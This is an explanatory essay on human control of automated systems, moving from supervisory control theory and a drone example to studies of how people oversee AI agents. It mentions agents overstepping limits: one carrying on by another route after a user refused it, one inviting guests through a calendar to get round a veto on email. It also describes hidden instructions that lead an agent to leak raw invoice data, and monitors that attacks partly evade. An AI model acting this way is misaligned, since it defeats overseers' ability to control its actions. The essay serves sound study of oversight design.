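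If the drone misses its site because the battery reading lagged, and the supervisor could not have known about the lag, the supervisor is not responsible for the miss. An engineer who knew about the lag, or should have tested for it, may be responsible instead. But there may be no one who meets the conditions for responsibility. For example, the engineer may have reported the lag and had good reason to think the operating company had corrected it, while the company reasonably believed the warning concerned a different model. In that case, the supervisor, the engineer and the company's managers would each have had some influence over the landing, but a regulator who held the supervisor responsible would be blaming someone who lacked the relevant control.

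## What can be guaranteed, and at which level of description

An inspector who has to approve the delivery drone before it enters service wants to know which outcomes the supervisor can rule out, whatever the flight computer and the landing sites do. Supervisory control theory provides proofs that settle such questions. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded it in the 1980s, with applications such as factories and communication networks in mind. The theory also makes precise how control depends on granularity, since it may be possible to guarantee an outcome under one description of a process but not under another.

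### Events a supervisor can forbid

The theory describes a system by the events that can happen in it and their possible orders. A string is a finite sequence of events, such as "take-off, landing". The physically possible strings, including unfinished ones, make up the system's language, *L*. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham call an event controllable if the supervisor can prevent it. Events the supervisor cannot prevent, such as a machine's breakdown or the loss of a message, are uncontrollable.

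After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to permit next. The system then does one of the events still possible, and the supervisor has no influence over which. In this theory, a supervisor is a rule for making these decisions, and either a person or a computer can follow it.

Let *K* be the set of finished strings that satisfy some requirement, and let *K̄* contain all their beginnings, including the finished strings themselves. Let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. Then *K* is controllable if

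*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*

The left-hand side contains every acceptable beginning followed by one physically possible uncontrollable event (one the supervisor cannot prevent). The condition requires each resulting sequence to be an acceptable beginning too. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can enforce exactly *K* if and only if *K* meets both this condition and a technical one about which strings count as finished.

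*Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (Felli, Yadav and Sardina, 2016) gives the example of a machine that a user can switch on, operate and switch off. While it is on, it may break down, and the user can then repair or dismantle it. The requirement that the machine never breaks down is not controllable, because switching it on is acceptable and a breakdown can follow. The requirement that nobody ever dismantles the machine is controllable, because the user can always repair it instead.

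### The most freedom that still guarantees a rule

When a requirement fails the test, a supervisor may still be able to enforce a stricter one. Ramadge and Wonham showed that *K* always contains a single largest controllable set, the supremal controllable sublanguage. When controllable sets are merged, any acceptable beginning in the merged set comes from one of them, and no uncontrollable event can lead out of that one, so the merged set is also controllable. Merging all the controllable sets within *K* therefore gives the largest. Enforcing it leaves the system as much freedom as possible while still guaranteeing the requirement.

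To find this set, one starts with all the strings the rule allows and removes each one from which an uncontrollable event could break the rule. An uncontrollable event may then lead from a remaining string to a removed one, so one repeats the step until no more strings need to be removed. For "the machine never breaks down", the procedure removes every string in which somebody switches the machine on, leaving only the empty string, in which nothing happens.

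Ramadge and Wonham's own example leaves more behaviour possible under supervision. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of one-way doors, some for the cat and some for the mouse. The supervisor can shut any door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. Under the least restrictive solution, either animal may leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its starting room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms it can return from. Locking both animals in permanently would also keep them apart, but it would restrict them more than the requirements demand.

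### Three rules for the drone

Let A, B and C be the landing sites, from nearest to farthest. Suppose the drone circles until the flight computer steers it toward one of them, then flies there and lands. If the computer never steers it toward a site, the battery runs out and the drone comes down somewhere else. The supervisor can forbid take-off and can forbid the computer to steer toward a particular site. Coming down is uncontrollable, wherever it happens.

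The supervisor can guarantee the rule "the drone never comes down" only by keeping the drone on the ground. Take-off does not break the rule, but the drone can then come down, and nobody can prevent it. The procedure therefore removes every string that begins with take-off.

"The drone never lands at site C" also fails the test as it stands. Once the drone heads for C, it has not yet broken the rule, but it will land there and the supervisor can no longer stop it. The procedure removes only the strings in which the drone heads for C. The remaining strings are controllable because the supervisor can forbid that step. The supervisor can therefore let the drone take off and guarantee the rule with one veto in flight, against heading for C.

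The rule "the drone never lands at a closed site" is incomplete, because a drone that falls into a street satisfies it. The rule should be that the drone must land at one of the three sites and that the site must be open. We assume that at most one site closes, that it closes only before the drone heads for a site, and that the supervisor hears of it at once.

While the drone circles and all the sites are open, any of them could close at any moment. The supervisor is safe only if at least two sites are within reach, so that one would remain if another closed. All three are within reach until minute 5, and A and B until minute 12. After that only A is within reach, and if it closed, the drone would have nowhere to go. The supervisor must therefore have the drone heading for a site by minute 12, unless a site has already closed.

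A closure gives the supervisor more time only if the closed site is B or C. No other site will then close, so the drone can circle until minute 20 and still reach A. If A has closed, the deadline stays at minute 12, because B is now the nearest open site. The supervisor can gain time even from the closure of a site that is already out of reach. If C closes at minute 8, the drone loses no reachable site, and the supervisor gains eight minutes because A can no longer close.

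The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *r* be the number of open sites within reach and *m* the number of closures that could still happen. As long as the drone is circling, the supervisor needs

*r* > *m*

If two sites could close instead of one, and neither had closed yet, the drone would have to be on its way by minute 5.

### Forcing an event before the clock ticks

This derivation assumed that the supervisor can make the drone head for a site, a power that the basic theory does not include. If the flight computer kept the drone circling past minute 12, no veto would help.

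Timed versions of the theory solve this by treating the passage of time as an event. *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a "tick" marks the end of each unit of time. Nobody can forbid a tick, but the supervisor can pre-empt it by making another event happen first. Events that can do this are called forcible. To be controllable, the rule must still allow, after every acceptable beginning, each uncontrollable event that could come next. It must now also allow the tick, unless a forcible event that keeps to the rule is available.

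Suppose there is one tick a minute, so that the twelfth tick puts B out of reach. If the drone is still circling after eleven ticks and no site has closed, one more tick would leave it dependent on A. The supervisor has to pre-empt that tick by forcing the drone to head for A or B. If A closes during that last minute, the supervisor can still force the drone towards B before the tick. But a supervisor with no forcible event cannot prevent the twelfth tick or any tick before it, just as they cannot prevent a breakdown, so the procedure works back through the ticks until it removes take-off. A supervisor who can only veto events can therefore guarantee during flight that the drone never lands at site C, but can guarantee a landing at an open site only by never letting the drone take off.

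Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, treat forbidding and forcing as separate powers, and allow an event to be subject to either, both or neither. A pedestrian can force the event of crossing the street, by hurrying in front of a slow car, or can give up crossing. Their example of an event that one can force but not forbid is the landing of a plane, which someone may bring about within 15 minutes but which nobody can prevent in the end. The drone's events, with a launch crew that decides when to launch, cover all the combinations:

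| Event | Can the supervisor forbid it? | Can the supervisor force it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Yes | No, the launch crew starts it |
| Heading for a site within reach | Yes | Yes |
| Coming down | No | Yes, by sending the drone to a site |
| A site's closing | No | No |

In Reniers and Cai's version, a forced event pre-empts every other event as well as the clock. The supervisor could then let the twelfth tick pass and force the drone towards A before A could close. A proof that relied on this would assume that the supervisor acts instantly, but people take time to react.

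How finely the clock divides time also matters. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a history of the field by Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), describes layered systems in which one tick at the upper level corresponds to several at the lower. If the upper clock ticks every five minutes, B drops out of reach between the second tick, at minute 10, and the third, at minute 15. A supervisor who has only this clock must act before minute 10 to be safe. The supervisor therefore has two minutes less to act than with a finer clock, although nothing about the drone has changed.

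A guarantee that something will remain possible is also weaker than a guarantee that it will happen in time. Ramadge and Wonham call a system nonblocking if it can still finish its task from any state it reaches. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle that moves between a charging area, two customer areas and two storage areas. Road works close one route, and the vehicle must not wait longer than one two-minute tick in one of the storage areas. A standard supervisor meets both requirements by forbidding some departures and forcing others. But it allows the vehicle to stand in the other storage area indefinitely, because a delivery remains possible.

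Zhang and colleagues therefore allow at most five ticks to reach a customer area and nine to reach the charger. A drone that can always still land is like the standing vehicle, except that its battery is running down.

### Leaving events out of the description

Suppose the description of a flight contains only two events, "take-off" and "landed", where "landed" covers coming down anywhere. After take-off, only "landed" can happen, and the supervisor cannot forbid it, so nothing after take-off is controllable. If the description also includes heading for each site and landing there, the supervisor can enforce many rules in flight, such as "never C" or "only A". The supervisor has the same powers in both cases, but the two-event description cannot express what they achieve.

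Engineers have a practical reason to leave events out of a model. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰ joint states, or nearly ten million, and calculations over so many states soon become unmanageable. Zhong and Wonham (1990), in *On the consistency of hierarchical supervision in discrete-event systems*, proposed two levels of control. At the lower level, an operator controls the real process. At the upper level, a manager controls a simplified model of it, receiving reports from the lower level and sending commands back.

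This arrangement risks giving the manager control only in the simplified model. Hierarchical consistency rules this out. In *Hierarchically Consistent Controlled Discrete Event Systems*, da Cunha and Cury describe it as the requirement that any task solvable at one level can be carried out by the level below. Two conditions together guarantee this consistency when the supervisor can observe every event.

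*Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) formally defines the observer property. Let *Q* be the operation that erases every event missing from the coarse description. Take any detailed string *s* that could still lead to a finished one, and any finished coarse string *t* that begins with *Q*(*s*). The property requires some continuation *u* such that *su* is a finished detailed string and *Q*(*su*) = *t*. This means that any ending still possible given the coarse record must also be possible in the detailed process.

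A coarse description of the drone that contains only take-off and the landing site fails this test. At minute 15, the record shows only "take-off", so a landing at C still appears possible, although C has been out of reach for ten minutes. The description passes if it also includes heading for a site and the moments at which C, B and A drop out of reach. It must include these points of no return, but it can safely omit the other minutes, the gusts and the movements of the wing flaps.

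The other condition, output control consistency, concerns the list of coarse events that the manager can forbid. If a coarse event is on the list, the detailed events leading up to it since the previous coarse event must include at least one that the operator can forbid. If the coarse event is instead marked as uncontrollable, none of those detailed events may be one that the operator can forbid. Komenda and Masopust also define a local version, which is easier to satisfy. For a coarse event marked as uncontrollable, it requires that the process, from the current detailed state, either cannot reach that event next or can reach it by a route that the operator cannot block.

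### An abort button that does nothing

Suppose another company's drones drop parcels by parachute. The manager's screen shows two events, "drop begins" and "parcel delivered", and offers an "abort delivery" button between them, so the company lists delivery as something the manager can prevent. But the drone reports "drop begins" when its latch opens. By then the parcel is falling, and the operator has no event left to forbid. If the manager presses the button, the drone may turn for home, but the parcel will still land. The list therefore violates output control consistency.

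Reporting an earlier event only partly solves the problem. Suppose the screen shows "drone at address" before the latch opens, then either "parcel delivered" or "parcel returned". When the first message appears, the operator can still prevent delivery by keeping the latch shut. In the theory, the manager makes decisions only when a new message appears, but a real manager can press the button at any time, including a second after the latch opens, when the screen still shows "drone at address" and a return still appears possible.

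The observer property detects this fault because the coarse record still allows an outcome that the real process can no longer reach. The company could fix it by adding "latch open" as a separate event and disabling the button once that event occurs. A software agent's dashboard needs the same fix if it shows "sending" while waiting for the recipient's server to confirm a message that nobody can recall any longer.

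A manager at the coarse level can also have real control but be unable to prevent one outcome without preventing another. Suppose Ana and Ben have adjoining gardens, and the wind determines which one a parcel lands in. The manager can prevent a landing in Ana's garden only by keeping the latch shut, which also prevents a landing in Ben's. Wonham and colleagues note that a manager may be disappointed to find the lower level behaving more restrictively than the simplified model suggested. The remedy is again to add detail to the upper model, but they warn that it can then grow even larger than the lower one, which defeats its purpose.

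### Herds, sheep and requisite variety

A coarse description may leave out individuals instead of steps. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as being able to choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They add that someone can control a goal but not one of its sub-goals, or the reverse. For example, they say a shepherd with a dog can move the herd as a whole without directly controlling each sheep at all times.

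Whether control of the herd extends to each sheep depends on what the shepherd can guarantee. If the shepherd can guarantee that all fifty sheep are in the pen by dusk, the guarantee covers each sheep, even though the shepherd cannot determine its route or its place in the queue. If the shepherd can guarantee only that at least 45 are in, no particular sheep is guaranteed to be there. Similarly, a fleet operator who can guarantee only that 99 of every 100 drones land at an approved site controls the fleet to a high standard, but cannot guarantee a safe landing site for the particular drone flying over someone's home.

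Control of each part does not guarantee control of the whole either. A dog that can fetch back any one sheep may be helpless if ten bolt in different directions. Chin and colleagues explain such failures with the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. A system can reliably achieve its goal only if it has enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it meets. A heating system needs enough power for a blizzard, but however powerful it is, it will fail if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. The condition *r* > *m* is a requirement of this kind, since the supervisor needs more usable sites than there are closures to come.

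Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. A heater that could warm the room in a blizzard has less effective variety if someone has set it never to run at full power. At minute 3 the drone's supervisor can choose among three sites, but a supervisor who always accepts the computer's recommendation has, in effect, only one response. An inspector who counted the available sites would overestimate that supervisor's control.

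Ramadge and Wonham prove that two supervisors, each of which alone leaves a system able to finish its task, may together leave it stuck. Suppose that at minute 8, when C is already out of reach, one official forbids landing at A because of a football match and another forbids landing at B because of building work. The drone would still have a landing site under either veto alone, but it has none under both.

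According to their theorem, the two supervisors can safely work together if their rules do not conflict, meaning that any sequence of events both rules accept so far can be completed in a way both accept. Wonham and colleagues describe a further conflict that involves timing, in which one supervisor may forbid an event that another needs to force before the next tick. An inspector who approved each supervisor's powers separately would miss both kinds of conflict.

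Giving up control of the parts can even help. Chin and colleagues cite Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an institution has to give up some low-level control to achieve its larger aims. Knowledge workers, for instance, may need freedom to find the best solution to a complex problem. A shepherd who tried to lead fifty sheep on separate ropes would control each sheep's path more closely but would probably lose control of the herd.

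### Known models and reliable observation

All these guarantees hold for a model of the process. They carry over to the real process only if the model includes every possible sequence of events and the supervisor observes the events on which the decisions depend. Some machines come close enough to meeting these conditions. Wonham and colleagues mention the patient support system of an MRI scanner, with more than six billion states, and a canal lock at Tilburg in the Netherlands. They also report that there were still few realistic industrial applications in 2018, mainly because of a lack of suitable software and of engineers used to this kind of modelling.

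If some events are invisible to the supervisor, the supervisor must make the same decision after any two histories that look the same. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the set of all states that fit the observations so far. To guarantee that a rule is kept, the supervisor must choose actions that are safe for every state in this set.

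For the drone, it matters which closures the supervisor hears about. If news from A fails to arrive, A may have closed without the supervisor's knowledge, but silence from B still means that B is open. The supervisor can send the drone there until minute 12. The guarantee weakens as more news is lost:

| Closures the supervisor hears about | Safe choice if no news has come | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
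| A, B and C | A or B | Minute 12 |
| B and C | B | Minute 12 |
| C only | C | Minute 5 |
| None | None, so the drone must not take off | – |

Losing observation of one site takes a choice away from the supervisor but adds no time, while losing observation of a second adds seven minutes. Wonham and colleagues add that when a supervisor cannot observe everything, there is generally no single least restrictive solution. There may be several different supervisors that cannot be made more permissive, with none better than all the others.

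The model itself may also be uncertain. In *Hierarchical Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad replace the single known system with a finite family of possible ones, each with its own requirement. If the drone's battery might last for 27, 28, 29 or 30 minutes, the supervisor can plan for 27. The deadline then moves from minute 12 to minute 9, the last minute at which B is certain to be within reach. This works because somebody can list the possibilities and identify the worst.

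Such a list is hard to write for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training instead of explicit instructions. Chin and colleagues stress that a decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to influence, and that it may face disturbances nobody knew of in advance. Suppose the software agent that organises a workshop must not invite any guest before the organiser approves the guest list. An engineer models "send email" as the only way to invite anyone and proves that a veto on it enforces the rule. The agent then adds the guests to a shared calendar entry, and the calendar program automatically invites them. The proof was correct for the model, but the model omitted the calendar invitation as an event. Even a complete model could become out of date if the agent is retrained or given a new tool.

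Observation is less reliable too. A simple switch can detect a latch opening, but detecting that a site is clear of people or that a message is misleading may require another learned system, which will sometimes be wrong. If a camera program classifies an occupied field as empty, the supervisor receives a false report, whereas the theory of partial observation usually deals with missing reports. An engineer could include misreadings in the model, but would have to know which ones can occur.

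Some guarantees are still possible despite these difficulties. A veto does not depend on predicting what a learned agent will do, because the theory already lets the system choose freely among the permitted events. "The agent never uses the payment tool" can hold if an ordinary program checks every request for the tool and the agent has no other access to the money. Forcing an event is harder. If the supervisor tells the agent to send the guests a correction, the added instruction in the model's input makes a correction likely, but the agent may still do something else. To make the correction a forcible event, the designer has to let the supervisor send it through an ordinary program that works without the agent.

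## Whether the supervisor can use the power in time

Guarantees like these assume that the supervisor acts before the deadline, but people who can intervene sometimes don't. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and got caught in the steps. His shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

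The riders had enough control to intervene, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers also need enough understanding to recognise that they should act.

### A time budget

To use a power, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Let these stages take times *n*, *u*, *d* and *a*. If the first sign of trouble appears at time *s* and the point of no return comes at time *p*, the supervisor can use the power only if

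*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* ≤ *p* − *s*

Noticing includes any delay in the display, and acting includes the time a command needs to take effect. The delivery drone's supervisor must have the drone heading for a site by minute 12 in case one closes. If the four stages take two minutes, the supervisor has to start by minute 10.

We can fill in this budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A user can let it work without asking for approval until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch of work, or "turn", lasts around 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). For the time needed to understand and decide, we can use a figure from an experiment with simulated agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who could see an agent's full history took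 a median of 38.6 seconds to decide whether to allow its next step.

| | Sign appears at the start of the turn | Sign appears halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the turn ends | 45.0 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
| Understanding and deciding | 38.6 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Left for noticing and acting | 6.4 seconds | −16.1 seconds |

This estimate is rough, because it combines two groups of people and assumes that the harmful step comes last, but it suggests that someone watching an ordinary turn can rarely study a problem before the turn ends. Long turns leave more time. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. But few people watch a screen for 45 minutes, and a user who is doing something else may notice nothing until the end.

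The time a supervisor needs also depends on the kind of intervention. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) orders interventions by the mental effort they take, using the example of a car that parks itself. The easiest is to pause the car while small children walk past. Steering for a while, perhaps to keep the car off the soil around a tree, takes more effort, and changing a rule, such as how far from an obstacle the car turns back, takes still more. At higher levels, people try out changes to learn how the system responds, set rules for future occasions, or allow for side effects on other processes. Herrmann wants all of these to be temporary exceptions, after which the system resumes by itself.

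An intervention can require more effort without being harder to make in time. A driver who changes the turning distance before the car moves has to understand more about the system but does not have to react quickly. Taking over the steering halfway through requires both understanding and speed.

### Drivers and pilots

At level 3 on the standard scale of driving automation, the person in the driver's seat is not driving but must take over when the car asks (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*). In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to respond to such requests. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not using a handheld device,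 and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration rather than by a visual signal alone. But a driver can grab the wheel within three seconds without understanding why the car asked, so a carmaker that allowed time only for this response would leave out much of *u* and *d*.

Pilots have more training and a clearer rule. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned shortly before landing, the approach is "unstable", and airlines generally require the crew to go around (climb away and try again). The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety organisation, has reported that crews do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a normal landing, which may be why crews come to treat the rule as optional. These crews have the power to go around and usually have time to use it, so they must be failing mainly at noticing, understanding or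 deciding.

### Errors without a warning

The time budget starts when a sign of trouble appears, but an agent's mistakes may produce no sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work and had 36 participants each supervise the agent through six small programming tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the requirements in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

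Participants readily found the errors that made a test fail, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 that did not. For 34 of the 43 errors they left unresolved, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, though skill in the programming language did.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so another five minutes might not have helped those who missed the error. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who measured supervision by clicks and keystrokes would not identify them.

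A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

Showing people more of what the agent did is not an easy remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. Lists of every step overwhelmed people, while summaries hid errors. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, when the agent had added only two. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions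 helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People using the new display were also more confident when they missed an error than people using the old one.

### How often to ask for approval

An agent that asks for approval waits for the answer, so the supervisor is no longer limited by a deadline but by attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

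Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Of the 116 it let through, the testers refused 6.

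Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. Still, even fresh reviewers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem and asking less often would solve only part of it. If the automated check caught 89 percent of dangerous commands but referred them to the user instead of blocking them, and the user refused 17 percent of those, only about 15 percent of dangerous commands would be stopped (0.89 × 0.17). Referring a command to a person helps only if the warning makes them check more carefully, as the failed tests did for the programmers.

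*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) examines the same trade-off by simulating reviewers who tire. In the simulation, safety is greatest when the system refers only some of its actions to a person, and an attacker can weaken the review by flooding it with requests. The paper's results don't come from an experiment on people, but they are consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured.

Small approvals can also cover more than they seem to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, with some reports in both groups. A user who approves a request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the file contains, even though the request looks like one small step. The number of prompts therefore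 does not show how finely the supervisor is controlling the agent's effects.

Instead of asking the supervisor to approve each action, designers can ask for approval of a whole plan or at a few checkpoints. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses both options. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans may also give them more to disagree with, since most individual commands are harmless.

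A plan has the opposite weakness, because it can hide the step that matters. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name looks ordinary, and the request fits the plan the user had in mind.

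To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
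| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts around the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several chained steps, both fuller displays led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. In ordinary use, reviewers would also see violations in far fewer than half of requests, and might be less alert.

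These findings favour asking for approval rarely, just before irreversible actions, and showing the supervisor the steps that led to each request. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about once every 125 actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes grouping an agent's actions by goals and sub-goals, with updates at which the user can intervene.

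A refusal must also have a lasting effect. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A supervisor who rejects the email to the auditor may also have to reject a shared link and a calendar attachment, unless the refusal covers the outcome as well as the step.

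### What usage data can show

In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeds 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

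This is plausible, but a count of interruptions does not show how many turns needed one. If 9 turns in 100 contained a serious mistake, users who interrupted 9 might have caught every mistake or none. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing context or corrections. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's model classified these reasons because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

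The data also don't show that anyone learned to supervise better. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product. Measuring whether supervisors catch mistakes requires knowing where the mistakes are, so experimenters plant them.

Anthropic also advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiments on approval support this advice, although the company benefits from selling agents that interrupt their users less. They do not show that watching and interrupting works better than approving each action, since the people who missed silent errors could intervene at any time.

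### Gradual drift

Letting the drone circle for one more minute never looks dangerous, but after twenty such minutes none of the three landing sites is available. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, study a similar pattern in software agents. They define safety drift as a sequence of actions that are each safe in their immediate context but together violate a safety rule. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent looks up customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves a working file and emails the result. Each step seems reasonable, but the email includes raw customer data.

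They collected 357 runs of a language model on 40 simulated tasks. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful type of tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They combined these into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and estimated how likely an agent at each level was to commit a violation within five steps. In research and communication tasks, the probability was 85 percent at the "mild" level and 97 percent at the next level up. In system administration and debugging tasks, the probability was below 5 percent at every level.

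On 72 runs set aside for testing, a monitor based on these probabilities caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent and wrongly flagged 38.2 percent.

Much of the monitor's success may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 research and communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. Someone who flagged every run of these two types before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations, or 97 percent, and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs, or 12 percent. That is about as accurate as the monitor, though it would not show when to step in. The violations may also be overcounted, because Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled most steps by the tool and the sensitivity of the files. An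 agent that removed personal details before sending an email could still count as having leaked them.

They call a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85 percent. This is only a forecast, because a supervisor can still block the email until the agent sends it. Their result that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation follows from a model in which risk can keep rising and the agent never finishes its task, but they note that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

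A warning 3.7 steps ahead is useful only if it leaves the supervisor enough time to respond. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues needed 33 to 39 seconds with the two fuller displays. At that speed, each step would have to last about 9 or 10 seconds, or the agent would have to pause when the monitor raised the alarm.

A supervisor who watches single steps will miss drift, so they must watch a larger unit. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) argues for judging the whole trajectory, meaning everything a group of agents does to reach its final answer, because a restriction can become less effective along the way. But a person who has to read the whole trajectory faces too much detail, as did the people checking the web agent.

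Tracking whatever accumulates towards the harm is more practical. For the drone, this is the number of sites still within reach, and for a data leak, the connection between sensitive data and a recipient. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues records which earlier files each new file came from, so it can show that the auditor's attachment contains material from the raw invoices. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and when it blocked actions automatically, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. But designers have to know in advance which harm to look for, since a record of where files came from would not reveal that an agent was slowly overspending.

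### Control without a person at the moment of action

If people are slow, inattentive and easily tired, perhaps control should not depend on them while the system is running. Santoni de Sio and colleagues apply to automated cars the tracking and tracing conditions, under which a car can be under meaningful human control without an operator steering it. People other than the operator can exercise control before or after a run, for instance by setting limits in advance. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose that designers specify what a group of agents may do and that separate software enforce these limits, with pauses for human decisions at chosen points. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) already set controls beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it and review its work afterwards.

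This reply is strong where designers can anticipate the harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Developers can also look for patterns across thousands of runs that nobody would see in one, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. But retraining a system next month protects only future users, not the customer whose data an agent is about to send. Anthropic's automated check also missed 7 percent of the attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic had strengthened it against them.

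People also tend to come back into the process at its hardest moments. If Claude Code's automated check blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. The user, who hasn't been following the agent's work, then has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the check classifies as risky. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

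A coding agent can wait while its user works out what is happening, but a car at motorway speed can't, so it has to be able to reach a safe state by itself if the driver does not respond to its request to take over.

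## The unit of control in weapons and surgery

How much time a supervisor has to decide depends partly on what the supervisor is supposed to control. A commander who approves a mission may have days, while somebody who approves each strike may have seconds. Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners have disagreed for more than a decade about which unit a person should control, and have proposed at least five: the release of force, the selection of a target, the individual attack, the mission, and the weapon's whole life from design onwards.

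### Five candidates

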